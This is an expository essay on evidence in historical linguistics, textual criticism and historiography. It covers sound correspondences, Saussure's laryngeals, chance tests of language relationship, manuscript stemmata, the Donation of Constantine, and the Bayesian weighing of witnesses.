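The modern Greek word for "eye", *mati*, looks more like Māori *mata* than Hawaiian *maka* does. But *mati* is a shortened form of an older word, *ommation*, and there is no series of words in which Greek sounds regularly match Polynesian ones. One similar pair can be a coincidence, but if Māori and Hawaiian were unrelated, every word in which Māori *t* matches Hawaiian *k* would be a separate coincidence. Related words need not look alike. Armenian *erku*, "two", comes from the same ancestor as English *two*, and other Armenian words also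 have *erk-* where related words in other languages point to an original *dw-*.

In 1878 Karl Brugmann and Hermann Osthoff, two of the Leipzig linguists known as the Neogrammarians, declared that sound laws have no exceptions. If a linguist could claim that *t* became *k* for no reason in some words but not in others, almost any two words could count as relatives. So an exception needs an explanation that applies to other words too. For example, Latin *t* normally corresponds to *th* in Gothic, an early Germanic language, as in *frater* and *brothar*, "brother". But Latin *pater*, "father", corresponds to Gothic *fadar*, with a *d*. Around 1875 the Danish linguist Karl Verner found that the difference depended on where the accent had once fallen. Sanskrit, which preserved the old accent, has it just before the *t* in "brother" and after the *t* in "father". No one could have found the rule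 from the Germanic languages alone, because they had since moved the accent to the first syllable.

Linguists allow some irregular changes. Russian *devyat'*, "nine", should begin with *n*, and probably took its *d* from *desyat'*, "ten", which people say straight after it when counting. This explanation is reasonable, but if every third word needed one like it, the sound changes would not be regular. Loanwords cause a different problem, because they can also show regular correspondences. Persian is not related to Arabic, but has more words from it than from its own ancestor. Languages can borrow even basic words. English took *they* from Norse, and Finnish took its word for "mother" from Germanic.

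Linguists can check the method against Latin, because both Latin and its descendants are known. A linguist who had only Italian, Spanish and French could recover the *k* sound at the start of *catena*, "chain", although French now has a *sh* sound there. But the linguist could not recover the full set of Latin noun endings, because the modern languages have lost them.

### Saussure's missing sounds

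In 1878, the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure published a study of the vowels of Proto-Indo-European, the unrecorded ancestor of Greek, Latin, Sanskrit, English and many other languages. He inferred that the language had two sounds that had not survived in any of its descendants known at the time.

Many Indo-European roots have an *e* that disappears in some forms. Greek has *leipo*, "I leave", but *elipon*, "I left", in which only the *i* of the root's *ei* remains. The root for "stand" seems to follow another pattern, because a long *ā* alternates with a short *a*. Saussure proposed that the two patterns had once been the same:

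| Root | Form with *e* | Form without *e* |
|---|---|---|
| "leave" | *leip-* | *lip-* |
| "stand" | \**steA-*, later *stā-* | \**stA-*, later *sta-* |

The letter A stands for a lost sound that merged with the *e* before it to make a long vowel. A second sound, O, explained some cases of long *ō*. In the extracts translated in *A Reader in Nineteenth Century Historical Indo-European Linguistics*, Saussure defines both by their place in the root. Like the *i* of *leip-*, they follow the *e* and remain when the *e* drops out.

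*The Laryngeal Theory* (Jonsson, 1978) explains how Saussure found further support for his assumption about vowels in a class of Sanskrit verbs. The root *bhid*, "split", forms its present tense by inserting *na* before its last sound, which gives *bhi-na-d-mi*. *Punāmi*, "I purify", seems instead to add *nā* to the end of its root. But if that root once ended in A, the older form was *pu-ne-A-mi*, which has the same insertion before the root's last sound.

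Scholars could not read Hittite, the language of a Bronze Age empire in Anatolia, until after Saussure's death in 1913. In 1927 the Polish linguist Jerzy Kuryłowicz pointed out that Hittite has a consonant, written *ḫ*, in several places where the theory required a lost sound:

| Hittite | Related Latin word | Position of *ḫ* |
|---|---|---|
| *paḫš-*, "protect" | *pāscere*, "to feed" | After the vowel, where Latin has long *ā* |
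| *newaḫḫ-*, "renew" | *novāre*, "to renew" | After the vowel, where Latin has long *ā* |
| *ḫanti*, "front" | *ante*, "before" | Before an initial *a* |
| *ḫarki-*, "white" | *argentum*, "silver" | Before an initial *a* |

The words with long *ā* match Saussure's proposal best. He explained an initial *a* as A alone. Later linguists changed this to A followed by a vowel, which suits *ḫanti* better. Saussure said almost nothing about how A and O sounded. Jonsson calls them "algebraic" and thinks it most natural to take them as vowels. The Danish linguist Hermann Möller soon compared them with Semitic languages, reinterpreted them as consonants and added a third. Möller came closer to the kind of sound that had existed, though Saussure had already predicted where it occurred.

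The match is also incomplete. Kuryłowicz found *ḫ* only for A, not for O. In *Proto-Indo-European Phonology*, Winfred Lehmann lists about fifty Hittite words that seem to preserve a lost consonant, several of them doubtful. He considers this number remarkable given how few Hittite words have known relatives. But the Hittite words related to the roots for "put" and "give" have no *ḫ*, although the theory requires a lost consonant in both. Lehmann explains that *ḫ* survived inside words only next to certain sounds. That may be right, but the rule comes from the same Hittite words that it explains. Linguists have since proposed anything from one lost consonant to eight or more. Most now accept three, one of which usually left no *ḫ* in Hittite, so the absence of *ḫ* cannot count against that consonant. The best-supported part of the theory is still A after a vowel, because Saussure could not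 have adjusted it to fit a language that no one could yet read.

### "Red" in Swampy Cree

In 1924 the leading French linguist Antoine Meillet doubted that regular sound laws applied to the native languages of North America. The American linguist Leonard Bloomfield disagreed. Regular sound change, he wrote in an article the next year, was "either a universal trait of human speech or nothing at all, an error". In that article, *On the sound-system of Central Algonquian* (1925), he compared four related languages and found five sets of correspondences for groups of consonants ending in *k*:

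| Ancestor | Ojibwe | Fox | Plains Cree | Menomini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \**hk* | *kk* | *hk* | *hk* | *hk* |
| \**xk* | *kk* | *hk* | *sk* | *hk* |
| \**chk* | *sk* | *hk* | *sk* | *chk* |
| \**shk* | *shk* | *shk* | *sk* | *sk* |
| \**çk* | *sk* | *shk* | *hk* | *hk* |

No two rows are the same, and neighbouring sounds did not explain the differences, so Bloomfield gave each row its own ancestral cluster. Silverstein (2014) says in *In Praise of "Exceptionless"* that the only evidence for \**çk* was a stem meaning "red". A linguist willing to accept exceptions would have called the word irregular instead of reconstructing a separate cluster for it.

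Bloomfield then found that another dialect, Swampy Cree, has *htk* in this stem, a different cluster from those in its other words. He reported this in *A Note on Sound-Change* (1928). The editor of a 1931 book on method in the social sciences compared the discovery to that of Neptune, whose position astronomers had calculated before they saw the planet.

The comparison is too generous. Bloomfield had predicted that "red" once had a cluster of its own, but not that Swampy Cree would preserve it or that it would be *htk*. His *ç* was an arbitrary symbol, not a guess at the sound. If Swampy Cree had had *hk*, like Plains Cree, he could have said that two old clusters had merged there too, so the dialect could support his reconstruction but could hardly have refuted it. It was still good evidence, because a word that was irregular by accident would probably not have had a distinct cluster in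 another dialect as well. A later comparison with the eastern Algonquian languages split \**xk* in Bloomfield's list into two clusters.

### How many matches would chance produce?

Māori and Hawaiian are so similar that their relationship is obvious without statistics. Languages that separated many thousands of years ago have far fewer similarities, and some of these are bound to be due to chance. According to *Ringe Revisited*, Donald Ringe argued that supporters of very distant relationships had not ruled out chance, and he wanted an objective test of their claims.

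The test that Ringe (1992) set out in *On Calculating the Factor of Chance in Language Comparison* compares how often sounds match in lists of basic words with how often they would match by accident. Here is an invented example with 100 meanings:

1. In one language 10 of the words begin with *t*, and in the other 8 begin with *d*.
2. By chance, a *t* word and a *d* word should share a meaning about 100 × 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.8 times.
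3. The probability of five or more such matches is about 1 in 750.
4. If each language has 15 consonants that can begin a word, there are 225 pairs of consonants to try. If all had the same 1 in 750 chance, and were independent, at least one would do this well about 26% of the time.

A linguist who searched all the pairs and found one set of five matches would have only weak evidence. Three such sets would be much more persuasive, because the probability of finding them by chance is about 1 in 300.

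Ringe concluded that languages generally accepted as related pass such a test, and that others do not. In *Trask on Ringe* (1998), the linguist Alexis Manaster Ramer objected that, if so, no new relationship can ever pass, because the probabilities will not change. The objection is sound for languages Ringe had already tested with fixed lists. But no one had tested every pair, and discovering an older stage of a language could change the words on the list.

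The test can also miss real relationships, which is a more serious problem. *A Likelihood Ratio Test of Genetic Relationship among Languages* (2024) reports the criticism that the test failed to show that Latin and English are related, and that it counted correspondences no plausible sound change would produce. Failing the test is therefore poor evidence that two languages are unrelated. In 1970, Robert Oswalt introduced an alternative in which one of the lists is rearranged so that words no longer line up by meaning, and the matches are counted again. The rearranged lists serve as a control and work with any method of counting matches.

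The American linguist Joseph Greenberg looked for related languages by mass comparison. He compared basic words from many languages and grouped the languages whose words were most similar, without first establishing regular sound correspondences. Linguists now generally accept some of the families he recognised in Africa, but because of evidence from other methods, and other people had proposed those families before him. Almost all specialists reject Amerind, his single family for most of the native languages of the Americas.

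In Greenberg's defence, linguists have to notice similar words before they can test them for regularity, so mass comparison is a reasonable way to find hypotheses. He also thought that comparing many languages at once reduced the danger of chance resemblances, but that depends on how many languages are compared and how many of them must share a similarity. Suppose each unrelated language has a 5% chance of containing an acceptable match for a proposed ancestral word, and the linguist requires matches in at least three languages. With four languages, this happens by chance for about one word in 2,000. With twenty, it happens for about one in 13, so a list of 300 meanings would produce about 23 false families of words.

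Even 5% may be too low. If there are 1,000 equally common shapes for a root, and a linguist accepts three possibilities for each of its three sounds, 27 of the shapes will count as matches. If the linguist also accepts any of ten related meanings, the chance of an accidental match rises to about 24%. Igartua's *Sobre el factor de la casualidad en la comparación lingüística* compares one of Ringe's sceptical calculations with an optimistic one by John Bengtson and Merritt Ruhlen. Linguists cannot use probability theory to settle such a dispute until both sides agree on what counts as a match.

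### Etymology and context

A word's sounds may follow regular rules while its meaning changes unpredictably. Lehmann's list pairs a Hittite word for "lives" with a Sanskrit word for "dwells", which is similar in meaning, but it also pairs a Hittite word for "conquers" with a Sanskrit word for "protects". A translator who relied on Sanskrit would have read the second Hittite word as "protects".

Scholars can infer what a word meant from its relatives in other languages, which is arguing from etymology, or collect the passages in which it occurs and look for a meaning that suits them all, which is arguing from context. The German relative of English *deer* is *Tier*, "animal", and *deer* once meant that too. Someone who knew only German would get a useful hint from *Tier*, but would need to read a fair amount of modern English to discover that *deer* doesn't apply to fish. Fieldworkers studying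 a living language can ask its speakers.

Etymology helps very little with Etruscan, which people in central Italy spoke before Latin replaced it, because its only known relatives survive in even fewer texts. Its alphabet comes from the Greek one, so scholars can read the texts aloud. But Ferrara and Tamburini point out that the texts are mostly dedications, epitaphs and names on mirrors, and that even bilingual texts have not brought much progress.

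Bilingual inscriptions have helped with individual Etruscan words, such as *ci*, "three". A pair of Etruscan dice have a word on each face instead of dots: *thu*, *zal*, *ci*, *huth*, *mach* and *śa*. These are almost certainly the numbers from one to six. In the 1870s the German scholar Wilhelm Corssen, who thought that Etruscan was related to Latin, read them as a sentence about a man named Magus who had carved the dice as a gift. He could find Latin relatives for the words, but he ignored the fact that dice are used to show numbers.

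The dice alone do not show which word means which number, and six words can be matched to six numbers in 720 ways. *Thu* is opposite *huth*, *zal* is opposite *mach*, and *ci* is opposite *śa*. If opposite faces add up to seven, as on modern dice, 48 ways remain. Epitaphs use *ci* with the plural word for "sons", so *ci* does not mean "one".

In 1964 excavators at Pyrgi, on the coast north-west of Rome, found three gold tablets from about 500 BC, two in Etruscan and one in Phoenician. They record a dedication by Thefarie Velianas, the ruler of nearby Caere, to a goddess called Uni in Etruscan and Astarte in Phoenician. The Phoenician text mentions the third year of his reign, and one of the Etruscan texts contains the phrase *ci avil*. Scholars already thought that *avil* meant "year", because it appears in epitaphs beside numbers that are plausible ages at death. The tablets supported that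 meaning and made "three" the obvious meaning of *ci*. However, the two versions are not exact translations of each other, and much of the Etruscan is still disputed.

If *ci* is three and opposite faces of the dice add up to seven, then *śa* is four and *huth* is one, two, five or six. Some scholars have instead taken *huth* as four, because an ancient writer reports that Tetrapolis ("four towns") in Greece had the older name Hyttenia. This etymology depends on one similar-looking name and on the assumption that people there once spoke a language related to Etruscan. The argument from the dice is better but not conclusive, because opposite faces do not add up to seven on all ancient dice.

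### Words that occur only once

In many collections of texts, around half of the different words occur only once. Suppose that a word could have any of 1,000 meanings, and that each new kind of passage rules out four-fifths of the remaining meanings. One passage leaves 200 possibilities, two leave 40, three leave 8, and four leave one or two. Repeated formulas hardly help, since a hundred epitaphs with *avil* and a number would suit "winter" or "harvest" as well as "year". A scholar with only one passage cannot test a proposed meaning elsewhere, or even be sure that the word is not a copying mistake.

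In the Hebrew Bible, God tells Noah to make the ark of *gofer* wood, a word that occurs nowhere else. The passage shows only that *gofer* was suitable for a large boat. Some interpreters have connected it with Greek *kyparissos*, "cypress", a good timber for ships. Others have connected it with Hebrew *kofer*, "pitch", which occurs in the same verse, and take the phrase to mean wood coated with pitch. Both meanings suit the story. To choose between them, a linguist would want other words in which *g* corresponds to *k*. Without these, either resemblance may be a coincidence, like the one between *mata* and *mati*.

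## How do historians weigh copies and witnesses?

An odd word in an ancient text may be a copying mistake, but editors can rarely check it against the author's own manuscript, because hardly any survive. They usually have only later copies, which disagree with each other. In textual criticism, editors compare these copies to decide what the author wrote. Historians have a similar problem when several chronicles describe the same event. In both cases, the number of sources matters less than where each one got its information.

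### A family tree from shared mistakes

If two manuscripts contain the same mistake, both probably descend from a copy that already had it. The German philologist Karl Lachmann was among the first to apply this idea systematically, in the nineteenth century, as *Predicate Logic as a Modeling Language* (2013) notes. Editors use it to draw a family tree of the manuscripts, called a stemma. Here is an invented example with four manuscripts of a lost chronicle:

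| Manuscript | Text |
|---|---|
| A | In spring the ring sent ten bishops against Paphos, and the priests wept. |
| B | In string the king sent ten bishops against Paphos, and the priests wept. |
| C | In spring the king went ten ships against Paphos, and the prices fled. |
| D | In spring the king sent tin ships against Paphos, and the prices fled. |

1. A and B have *bishops* where the sense requires *ships*. Two scribes working separately would hardly both make this mistake, so A and B probably descend from a lost copy, X, that contained it.
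2. C and D share *prices*, where the sense requires *priests*. They probably descend from another lost copy, Y.
3. A has *ring* and B has *string*, so neither is likely to be the source of the other, though a scribe could have corrected such an obvious slip. The same goes for *went* in C and *tin* in D.
4. X and Y both go back to a manuscript that editors call the archetype. It had *ships*, which Y preserved, and *priests*, which X preserved. For each of the four mistakes that occur only once, the other three manuscripts supply the right word.
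5. The archetype had either *wept* or *fled*. Each branch supports one of them and both make sense, so the tree cannot settle the matter.

Shared correct readings don't help historians group manuscripts. C and D share *ships* only because the archetype had it, and any other careful copy would have it too. Counting manuscripts doesn't help either. If twenty more copies of A turned up, *wept* would appear in 22 manuscripts and *fled* in only two, but each reading would still have the support of just one branch.

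Some shared mistakes are better evidence than others that two copies are related. A tired scribe might easily write *prices* for *priests*, so the link between C and D is less certain than the link between A and B. *Stemma* (2026), which borrows the method to trace the origins of AI language models, states the general rule that a shared variant is weaker evidence the more easily it could have arisen independently.

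The method also assumes that each scribe copied from a single manuscript. Some scribes compared two and took readings from both, which editors call contamination. If the scribe of D had also consulted A and adopted *bishops*, D would share mistakes with both branches, and the diagram would no longer be a tree because D would have two parents.

When the family tree of manuscripts doesn't settle which of two readings is original, editors often prefer the harder one, which a scribe would have been more tempted to change. Some manuscripts of the Gospel of Mark introduce a quotation with "in Isaiah the prophet", and others with "in the prophets". The quotation combines Isaiah with Malachi. A scribe who noticed this had a reason to write "the prophets", while nobody had an obvious reason to make the opposite change, so most editors print "Isaiah". The strength of the argument is how often scribes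 make the first kind of change divided by how often they make the second, which is a likelihood ratio.

The rule works only for changes that scribes made while thinking about the meaning. *Tin ships* is a harder reading than *ten ships*, but it is a slip of the pen. An editor also has to judge what a medieval scribe would have found hard, which may not be what puzzles a modern reader. The rule doesn't help an editor choose between *wept* and *fled*.

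### Too many trees with two branches

In 1928 the French philologist Joseph Bédier examined the stemmata (family trees of manuscripts) that editors had published and found that 95.5% of them divided into exactly two branches at the top. He suspected that the editors were responsible, because a tree with two branches lets the editor choose whenever they disagree, while a third branch would settle most disagreements by two against one. An editor who kept looking for shared mistakes until only two branches remained would have gained many of these choices, perhaps without noticing. Bédier preferred to print one good manuscript with as few changes as possible. Stemmata still have severe critics among material philologists, who study each manuscript as an object in its own right, according to *A digital perspective on the role of a stemma in material-philological transmission* (2025).

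One reply to Bédier is that the loss of manuscripts produces two-branched trees even when editors do nothing to favor them. Suppose that scribes made three copies of an original, and that each copy had a 50% chance of having any descendants today. All three branches survive one time in eight, and exactly two survive three times in eight. So when more than one branch survives, there are exactly two 75% of the time.

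Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025), in *On the Transmission of Texts*, tested this explanation with a simulation of French tales of chivalry. At each short time step, every manuscript had a fixed chance of being copied and of being lost. Copying stopped after 250 simulated years, when printing took over, and losses continued for another 250. A program then drew the correct stemma for the surviving manuscripts. The rates that best matched the number and dates of real surviving manuscripts gave each manuscript an average of about two copies and a half-life of 40 to 60 years. Between 60% and 64% of the simulated trees had two branches at the top.

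This shows that an honest editor should expect two branches more often than not, and Camps and colleagues say it solves Bédier's paradox. But 77% of the 117 real stemmata in their collection have two branches (uncertainty range 65 to 86%), so chance does not explain all of them. The simulated editor never makes a mistake, so the remaining gap could come from the bias that Bédier suspected. It could also come from something missing in the model, such as some manuscripts being much more likely than others to be copied or destroyed. The real trees are also more lopsided than the simulated ones.

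In the simulation, the archetype was typically two generations of copying later than the author's original. Every surviving manuscript inherits the mistakes that scribes made in between, so comparing the manuscripts cannot reveal them. An editor can only notice that a passage makes poor sense and guess what the author wrote.

### Manuscripts with a known history

Programs that biologists use to build family trees of species can also build stemmata, the family trees of manuscripts, by comparing words instead of units of DNA. The University of Cambridge's *Evolution of non-biological systems* reports that one of them sorted manuscripts of Chaucer's Wife of Bath's Prologue into much the same groups as earlier scholars had. This agreement is encouraging, but the program and the scholars could both be wrong, and no one knows the true tree to check them against.

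Researchers have therefore created their own manuscript traditions. Matthew Spencer and colleagues (2004) had volunteers copy out an English translation of a passage from *Parzival*, a medieval German romance, and recorded who copied from whom. The result was 21 manuscripts of under a thousand words each. The biologists' programs produced trees close to the true one. An exact match was impossible because most such programs put every surviving manuscript at the tip of a branch, and some of these manuscripts were the ancestors of others.

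Teemu Roos and Tuomas Heikkilä (2009) compared various methods on three artificial traditions: *Parzival*; a French text in 13 copies; and Heinrichi, a larger set for which volunteers made 67 handwritten copies of an old Finnish poem. The researchers withheld 30 of the 67 to imitate the loss of manuscripts. The University of Helsinki has published benchmark data of this kind, with the true answer and the scoring rules, so that others can test new methods.

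Roos and Heikkilä scored each proposed tree by comparing it with the true tree. They took three manuscripts at a time and checked whether the two trees agreed on which of the second and third was closer to the first. A random tree would get about half of these comparisons right. On Heinrichi, the best methods got roughly three-quarters right, including the standard biological method of choosing the tree that requires the fewest changes. A general-purpose program that judged similarity by how well two texts compress together did considerably worse.

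Those scores are well above chance, but a published stemma could still easily be wrong in its details. Real traditions are probably harder to reconstruct, because medieval scribes had more reason than volunteers to improve the text, and language changes over five centuries of copying. Roos later warned, in a talk listed in the University of Bergen's *Studia Stemmatologica*, that scholars who use these programs often cannot tell how uncertain the results are.

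### Constantine's gift

Even a perfectly copied document may be a forgery. In the Donation of Constantine, the fourth-century Roman emperor supposedly thanks Pope Sylvester for curing his leprosy, makes him head of all the other patriarchs and gives him vast regions of the empire. Supporters of the papacy cited it for centuries. The German churchman Nicholas of Cusa noticed that it did not fit other documents, according to HistoryLab's *Discourse on the forgery of the alleged donation of Constantine*. In about 1440, the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla argued in detail that it was a fake. Christopher Coleman published an English translation of Valla's *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine* in 1922.

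Valla's best evidence was anachronism. The emperor calls his officials satraps, a title for Persian governors that Valla thought no Roman of the time would have used for them. He also lists Constantinople among the seats of the patriarchs, although Constantine had not yet founded the city at the supposed date of the grant. Valla added that the Latin was too poor for an emperor's chancery.

An anachronism gives the earliest possible date for the words that contain it. It does not always date the whole document, because a later scribe might have modernised a name in a genuine text. The Donation is hard to defend in this way because it contains several anachronisms, and two of them, the satraps and Constantinople, occur in the part that makes the grant. Anyone who removed them as later additions would have to rewrite the decree.

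Lorenzo Valla's arguments mainly rule out a fourth-century date for the Donation of Constantine, although History of Information's *Lorenzo Valla Proves that the Donation of Constantine is a Forgery* credits him with showing that its style belongs to the eighth century. Later scholars worked out the closer date. To establish the latest possible date, they needed a different kind of evidence, such as a ninth-century collection of church law that already includes the Donation.

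Valla also argued from silence, pointing out that no writer of Constantine's time mentions the transfer. Silence is weak evidence when most texts have disappeared, but a change of government in half the empire would have affected laws, taxes and appointments for generations, and the surviving records show emperors still ruling the West. Valla was working for King Alfonso of Aragon, whose conflict with the pope gave Valla a motive to attack the document. That is a good reason to check his arguments, which readers can do without trusting him.

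### When two witnesses count as two

By Valla's time many writers had repeated the story of the Donation. They got it directly or indirectly from the forged text, so together they provided no more evidence than one witness.

The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how much it matters whether reports are independent. Suppose a historian puts the odds that a massacre took place at 1 to 9, and thinks a chronicler would have an 80% chance of reporting it if it happened and a 20% chance if it didn't, because enemies of the king spread such stories. One report has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, which raises the odds to 4 to 9. A second, independent report multiplies them by 4 again, to 16 to 9. If the second chronicler simply copied the first, his report was certain to agree whether or not the massacre happened, so its ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 9.

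| Reports of the massacre | Combined ratio | Probability that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 31% |
| Two, the second copied from the first | 4 | 31% |
| Two, with an even chance that the second was copied | 6 | 40% |
| Two independent | 16 | 64% |
| Five independent | 1,024 | 99% |

In the third row, the second report would agree with the first 90% of the time if the massacre happened and 60% of the time if it didn't, which gives a ratio of only 1.5. A moderate suspicion of copying therefore removes most of the value of a second witness.

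Two chroniclers can also lack independence even if neither read the other. If both belonged to a party that hated the king, they might separately have believed the same false rumour. Witnesses to a real event naturally agree because they saw the same thing, so the historian needs to know how likely they would be to agree if the event had never happened.

In *Evaluating testimony from multiple witnesses*, Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch found that people without special training consistently gave corroborating reports less weight than Bayes' rule does.

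Agreement between witnesses is much stronger evidence when it extends to details that no one would guess. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker (2020), in *Philosophy of Historiography*, gives the example of two people who have eaten at the same restaurant and are asked separately for its phone number. Neither trusts their own memory, but both give the same seven digits. Suppose that each has only a 10% chance of remembering the number and otherwise picks one at random. They will both remember it one time in 100, and will match by accident about one time in 10 million. When they do match, the odds that they remembered are about 100,000 to 1. (Tucker squares the one in 10 million, but the square is the chance that both would guess a number fixed in advance.) If one diner had overheard the other, their agreement would leave the probability at 10%. They could also agree because they made the same mistake,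 such as remembering their hotel's number instead.

*Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) shows that two testimonies can jointly support a claim even if neither supports it alone, provided that they agree on incidental details. This is why historians value two diaries that record the same minister sitting in the same chair at a meeting.

Historians are suspicious when witnesses agree too closely. Two people who describe a meeting from memory will choose different words and make different mistakes, so identical sentences suggest that one copied the other or that they prepared their stories together. Shared mistakes are especially strong evidence of this, as they are in manuscripts. Historians can also look for outside evidence, such as letters, of whether the witnesses were in contact.

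### History as a search for common causes

In *Our Knowledge of the Past* (2004), Tucker built a general theory of historical knowledge on this resemblance between witnesses and manuscripts. He argued that textual critics and historians both trace similar pieces of evidence back to a common cause, which is a lost manuscript for the critic and usually an event for the historian. Comparative linguists do the same with related words, and biologists with related species.

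In his later account, the inference has up to three stages:

1. The historian asks whether the similarities are more probable if the sources have some common origin than if they arose separately.
2. If so, the next step is to narrow down the possible origins, partly by working out the paths along which the information travelled.
3. With enough independent and detailed evidence, the historian can identify the origin itself.

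Tucker explains the first stage with the example of students who hand in identical exams. Identical essays almost certainly have a common source, but identical answers in mathematics may not, because each student could have found the one right answer alone. Similarities that serve a purpose are likewise weak evidence of common descent, because they can arise independently. Useless similarities are much stronger evidence, such as the feathers of birds that cannot fly or the word *bishops* in manuscripts A and B.

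Details can be lost each time someone copies or retells an account. If each copying or retelling has a 95% chance of preserving a detail, the detail has only a 36% chance of surviving twenty of them. Historians therefore prefer a letter from the time to a chronicle based on older chronicles, even if the chronicle is longer and better written.

The theory explains well why historians reject some sources and trust others. But agreement between sources can establish a common origin without showing that the origin was the event they describe. The many medieval accounts of Constantine's gift had a common origin in the forgery, and historians needed the anachronisms and the contradictions with other records to recognize it as one. The theory is also less useful when there is a single source. For example, much of what scholars know about ancient Greek philosophy depends on what Diogenes Laertius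 chose to record in his biographies of philosophers, and Tucker considers him a mediocre thinker.

A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts much of this account of evidence but objects to the sharp line Tucker draws between historical knowledge and interpretation. In Tucker's view, historians can agree on what the American New Deal did and still disagree about whether it was good for the country. The reviewer doubts that facts and values separate so cleanly, and thinks Tucker pays too little attention to how historians write. The reviewer also points out that historians do not calculate probabilities. This is a lesser problem, because a rough comparison is often enough, as when judging that two scribes were unlikely to invent the bishops independently.

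Tucker concedes that the evidence often fits several hypotheses equally well. He denies that this makes every hypothesis acceptable, because the same evidence may still exclude many others.

### Traces that separate rival causes

In *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* (2002), the philosopher Carol Cleland defended geology, palaeontology and similar fields against the charge that they are unscientific because they cannot test their claims by experiment. She argued that researchers in these fields propose rival explanations for the traces they have, then look for a "smoking gun", a further trace that one explanation accounts for much better than the others.

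Her main example is the extinction of the dinosaurs. Before 1980 the suggested causes included disease, climate change, volcanoes and an asteroid. Then Luis and Walter Alvarez reported that a thin layer of rock from the time of the extinction contained about ten parts per billion of the metal iridium, roughly thirty times the usual level. Only volcanoes or an asteroid could plausibly have put it there. Geologists next found quartz in the same layer with damage that impacts cause but volcanoes do not. This convinced most of them that an asteroid had struck, though not yet that it had killed the dinosaurs. For that, palaeontologists needed evidence that species had died out quickly and worldwide. This evidence came largely from fossils of ammonites, a group of shelled sea animals.

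Cleland thinks this method works because of an asymmetry in nature that David Lewis described. A ball that breaks a window scatters dozens of pieces of glass, and an investigator needs only a few of them to work out what happened. Most events leave far more traces than anyone needs to infer them. Predicting is harder, because throwing a ball does not guarantee a broken window. Experimenters use controls to deal with the other conditions that affect the result.

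The same asymmetry makes forgery difficult. To protect the Donation of Constantine from exposure, its forger would have had to alter the laws, letters and histories of several centuries.

Experimenters also get stuck when they cannot run another test. In 1976 the Viking landers added nutrients to Martian soil and detected a gas, as if microbes were feeding. Heating a sample to 160°C stopped the reaction, which also suggested life. But when the landers added nutrients a second time, the soil did not release the expected burst of gas. Nobody had anticipated this combination of results, and the landers could not carry out the new experiments needed to explain it. Most scientists decided the cause was chemical, but two of the original investigators continued to insist they had found life.

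Derek Turner replied in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) that Cleland's conclusion does not follow from the asymmetry. An event may leave abundant traces that researchers cannot find or interpret, and processes such as erosion destroy many of them. At the time, the colour of dinosaurs seemed a good example of something no one would ever know. Five years later, researchers identified pigment structures in the fossilised feathers of *Sinosauropteryx*, a small dinosaur, and concluded that it had a striped tail. This finding weakens the example more than Turner's objection, because feathers rarely fossilise so well and the colours of most dinosaurs remain unknown. Turner (2013) also argued that Cleland's account is incomplete, because scientific work can be historical in other ways.

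Cleland acknowledged that traces fade and may vanish, and that some true hypotheses may have no smoking gun. Her general optimism fits asteroid impacts better than conversations, because an impact leaves debris around the world, while a king's private words to a minister leave nothing unless someone writes them down and the paper survives. Camps and colleagues estimate that only about 1% of the manuscripts of French chivalric tales survive, and that 50 to 60% of the tales are completely lost. Other researchers, using a method from ecology, estimate that no more than 5.4% of manuscripts survive.

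Surviving texts are also an uneven sample, because people copied what they liked or needed. Currie (2020) argues in *Stepping Forwards by Looking Back* that philosophers have focused too much on the decay of evidence and too little on how researchers produce, store and manage data. A potsherd in a museum can still be useless for dating a building if the excavator did not record which layer it came from.

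## How are actions and intentions interpreted?

A historian can know exactly what someone did without knowing what the person meant by it. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave an example in 1968. Two boys quickly close and open their right eyes. One has a twitch and the other is winking at a friend, but a film would show the same movement for both. A third boy then winks clumsily to make fun of the second. When he practises at home in front of a mirror, he is rehearsing rather than twitching, winking or mocking anyone.

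The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz borrowed this example in 1973 to explain what anthropologists should record. A thin description mentions only the movement of the eyelid, while a thick description identifies the action. A thick description of the wink would include the fact that the boy moved his eyelid on purpose, to give a particular person a particular message, in a code they both knew, without the others noticing.

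An observer cannot tell a wink from a twitch by the eyelid alone, but can find evidence elsewhere. A twitch will probably continue when the boy is alone, while a winker usually waits until his friend is looking. Even so, an action is usually harder to interpret than a sign in a script. A sign keeps its value from word to word, but an observer who interprets one eyelid movement as a wink can still interpret the next as a twitch. People also have more reason to disguise their actions than a scribe has to disguise a list of jars.

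Geertz described anthropology as guessing at meanings and assessing the guesses, but he did not always show how he had assessed his own. In an essay on cockfights in Bali, he argued that the fights were a story the Balinese told themselves about status. Vincent Crapanzano objected in 1986 that Geertz attributed experiences to "the Balinese" without showing that any particular person had them. The objection is fair. Geertz reported that men almost never bet against a bird owned by their own kin, which is good evidence that the fights involved rivalry between groups but weak evidence of what the men felt as they watched.

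### The circle of part and whole

In hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, the hermeneutic circle is the principle that a reader understands the parts of a text through the whole and the whole through the parts. According to Mantzavinos's *Hermeneutics*, the German philologist Friedrich Ast was probably the first to draw attention to it, in 1808. Inwood's *Hermeneutics* (1998) states the principle as a restriction that nobody can understand either the parts or the whole without the other. Taken literally, this would prevent anyone from starting to read.

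In practice a reader starts with a guess. Suppose a historian finds an old letter that reads, "The bishop is lost and the queen is in danger. I shall move the king tonight. Burn this." The writer could be playing chess by post or plotting at court. If the historian assumes the letter is about chess, the bishop is a piece, and that reading then supports the assumption. The same circular reasoning works equally well for the plot.

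The circularity undermines the argument if the historian counts "bishop", "queen" and "king" as three pieces of evidence for chess, because their meanings were chosen to fit that reading. The words would fit the plot just as well, so their likelihood ratio is about 1. But if one plotter in ten would write "Burn this", and only one chess player in a thousand would, that sentence favours the plot by 100 to 1. A historian can still keep the chess reading by calling "Burn this" a joke, but that further assumption needs its own evidence.

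Mantzavinos points out that the hermeneutic circle is not a strictly logical circle, because it is neither a proof that assumes its conclusion nor a definition that uses the word it defines. The German philosopher Wolfgang Stegmüller argued that scientists face much the same difficulty when they separate facts from background knowledge. He compared a medieval love song with the quasar 3C 273, a very bright and distant object. In 1963 the astronomer Maarten Schmidt was trying to identify the lines in the quasar's spectrum. He could not recognise a line without knowing how far it had shifted from its usual place, or measure the shift without recognising the line. He solved this by noticing that several lines matched the pattern of hydrogen if they had all shifted by the same 16%. Because one shift had to fit all of them, he could not adjust each line separately.

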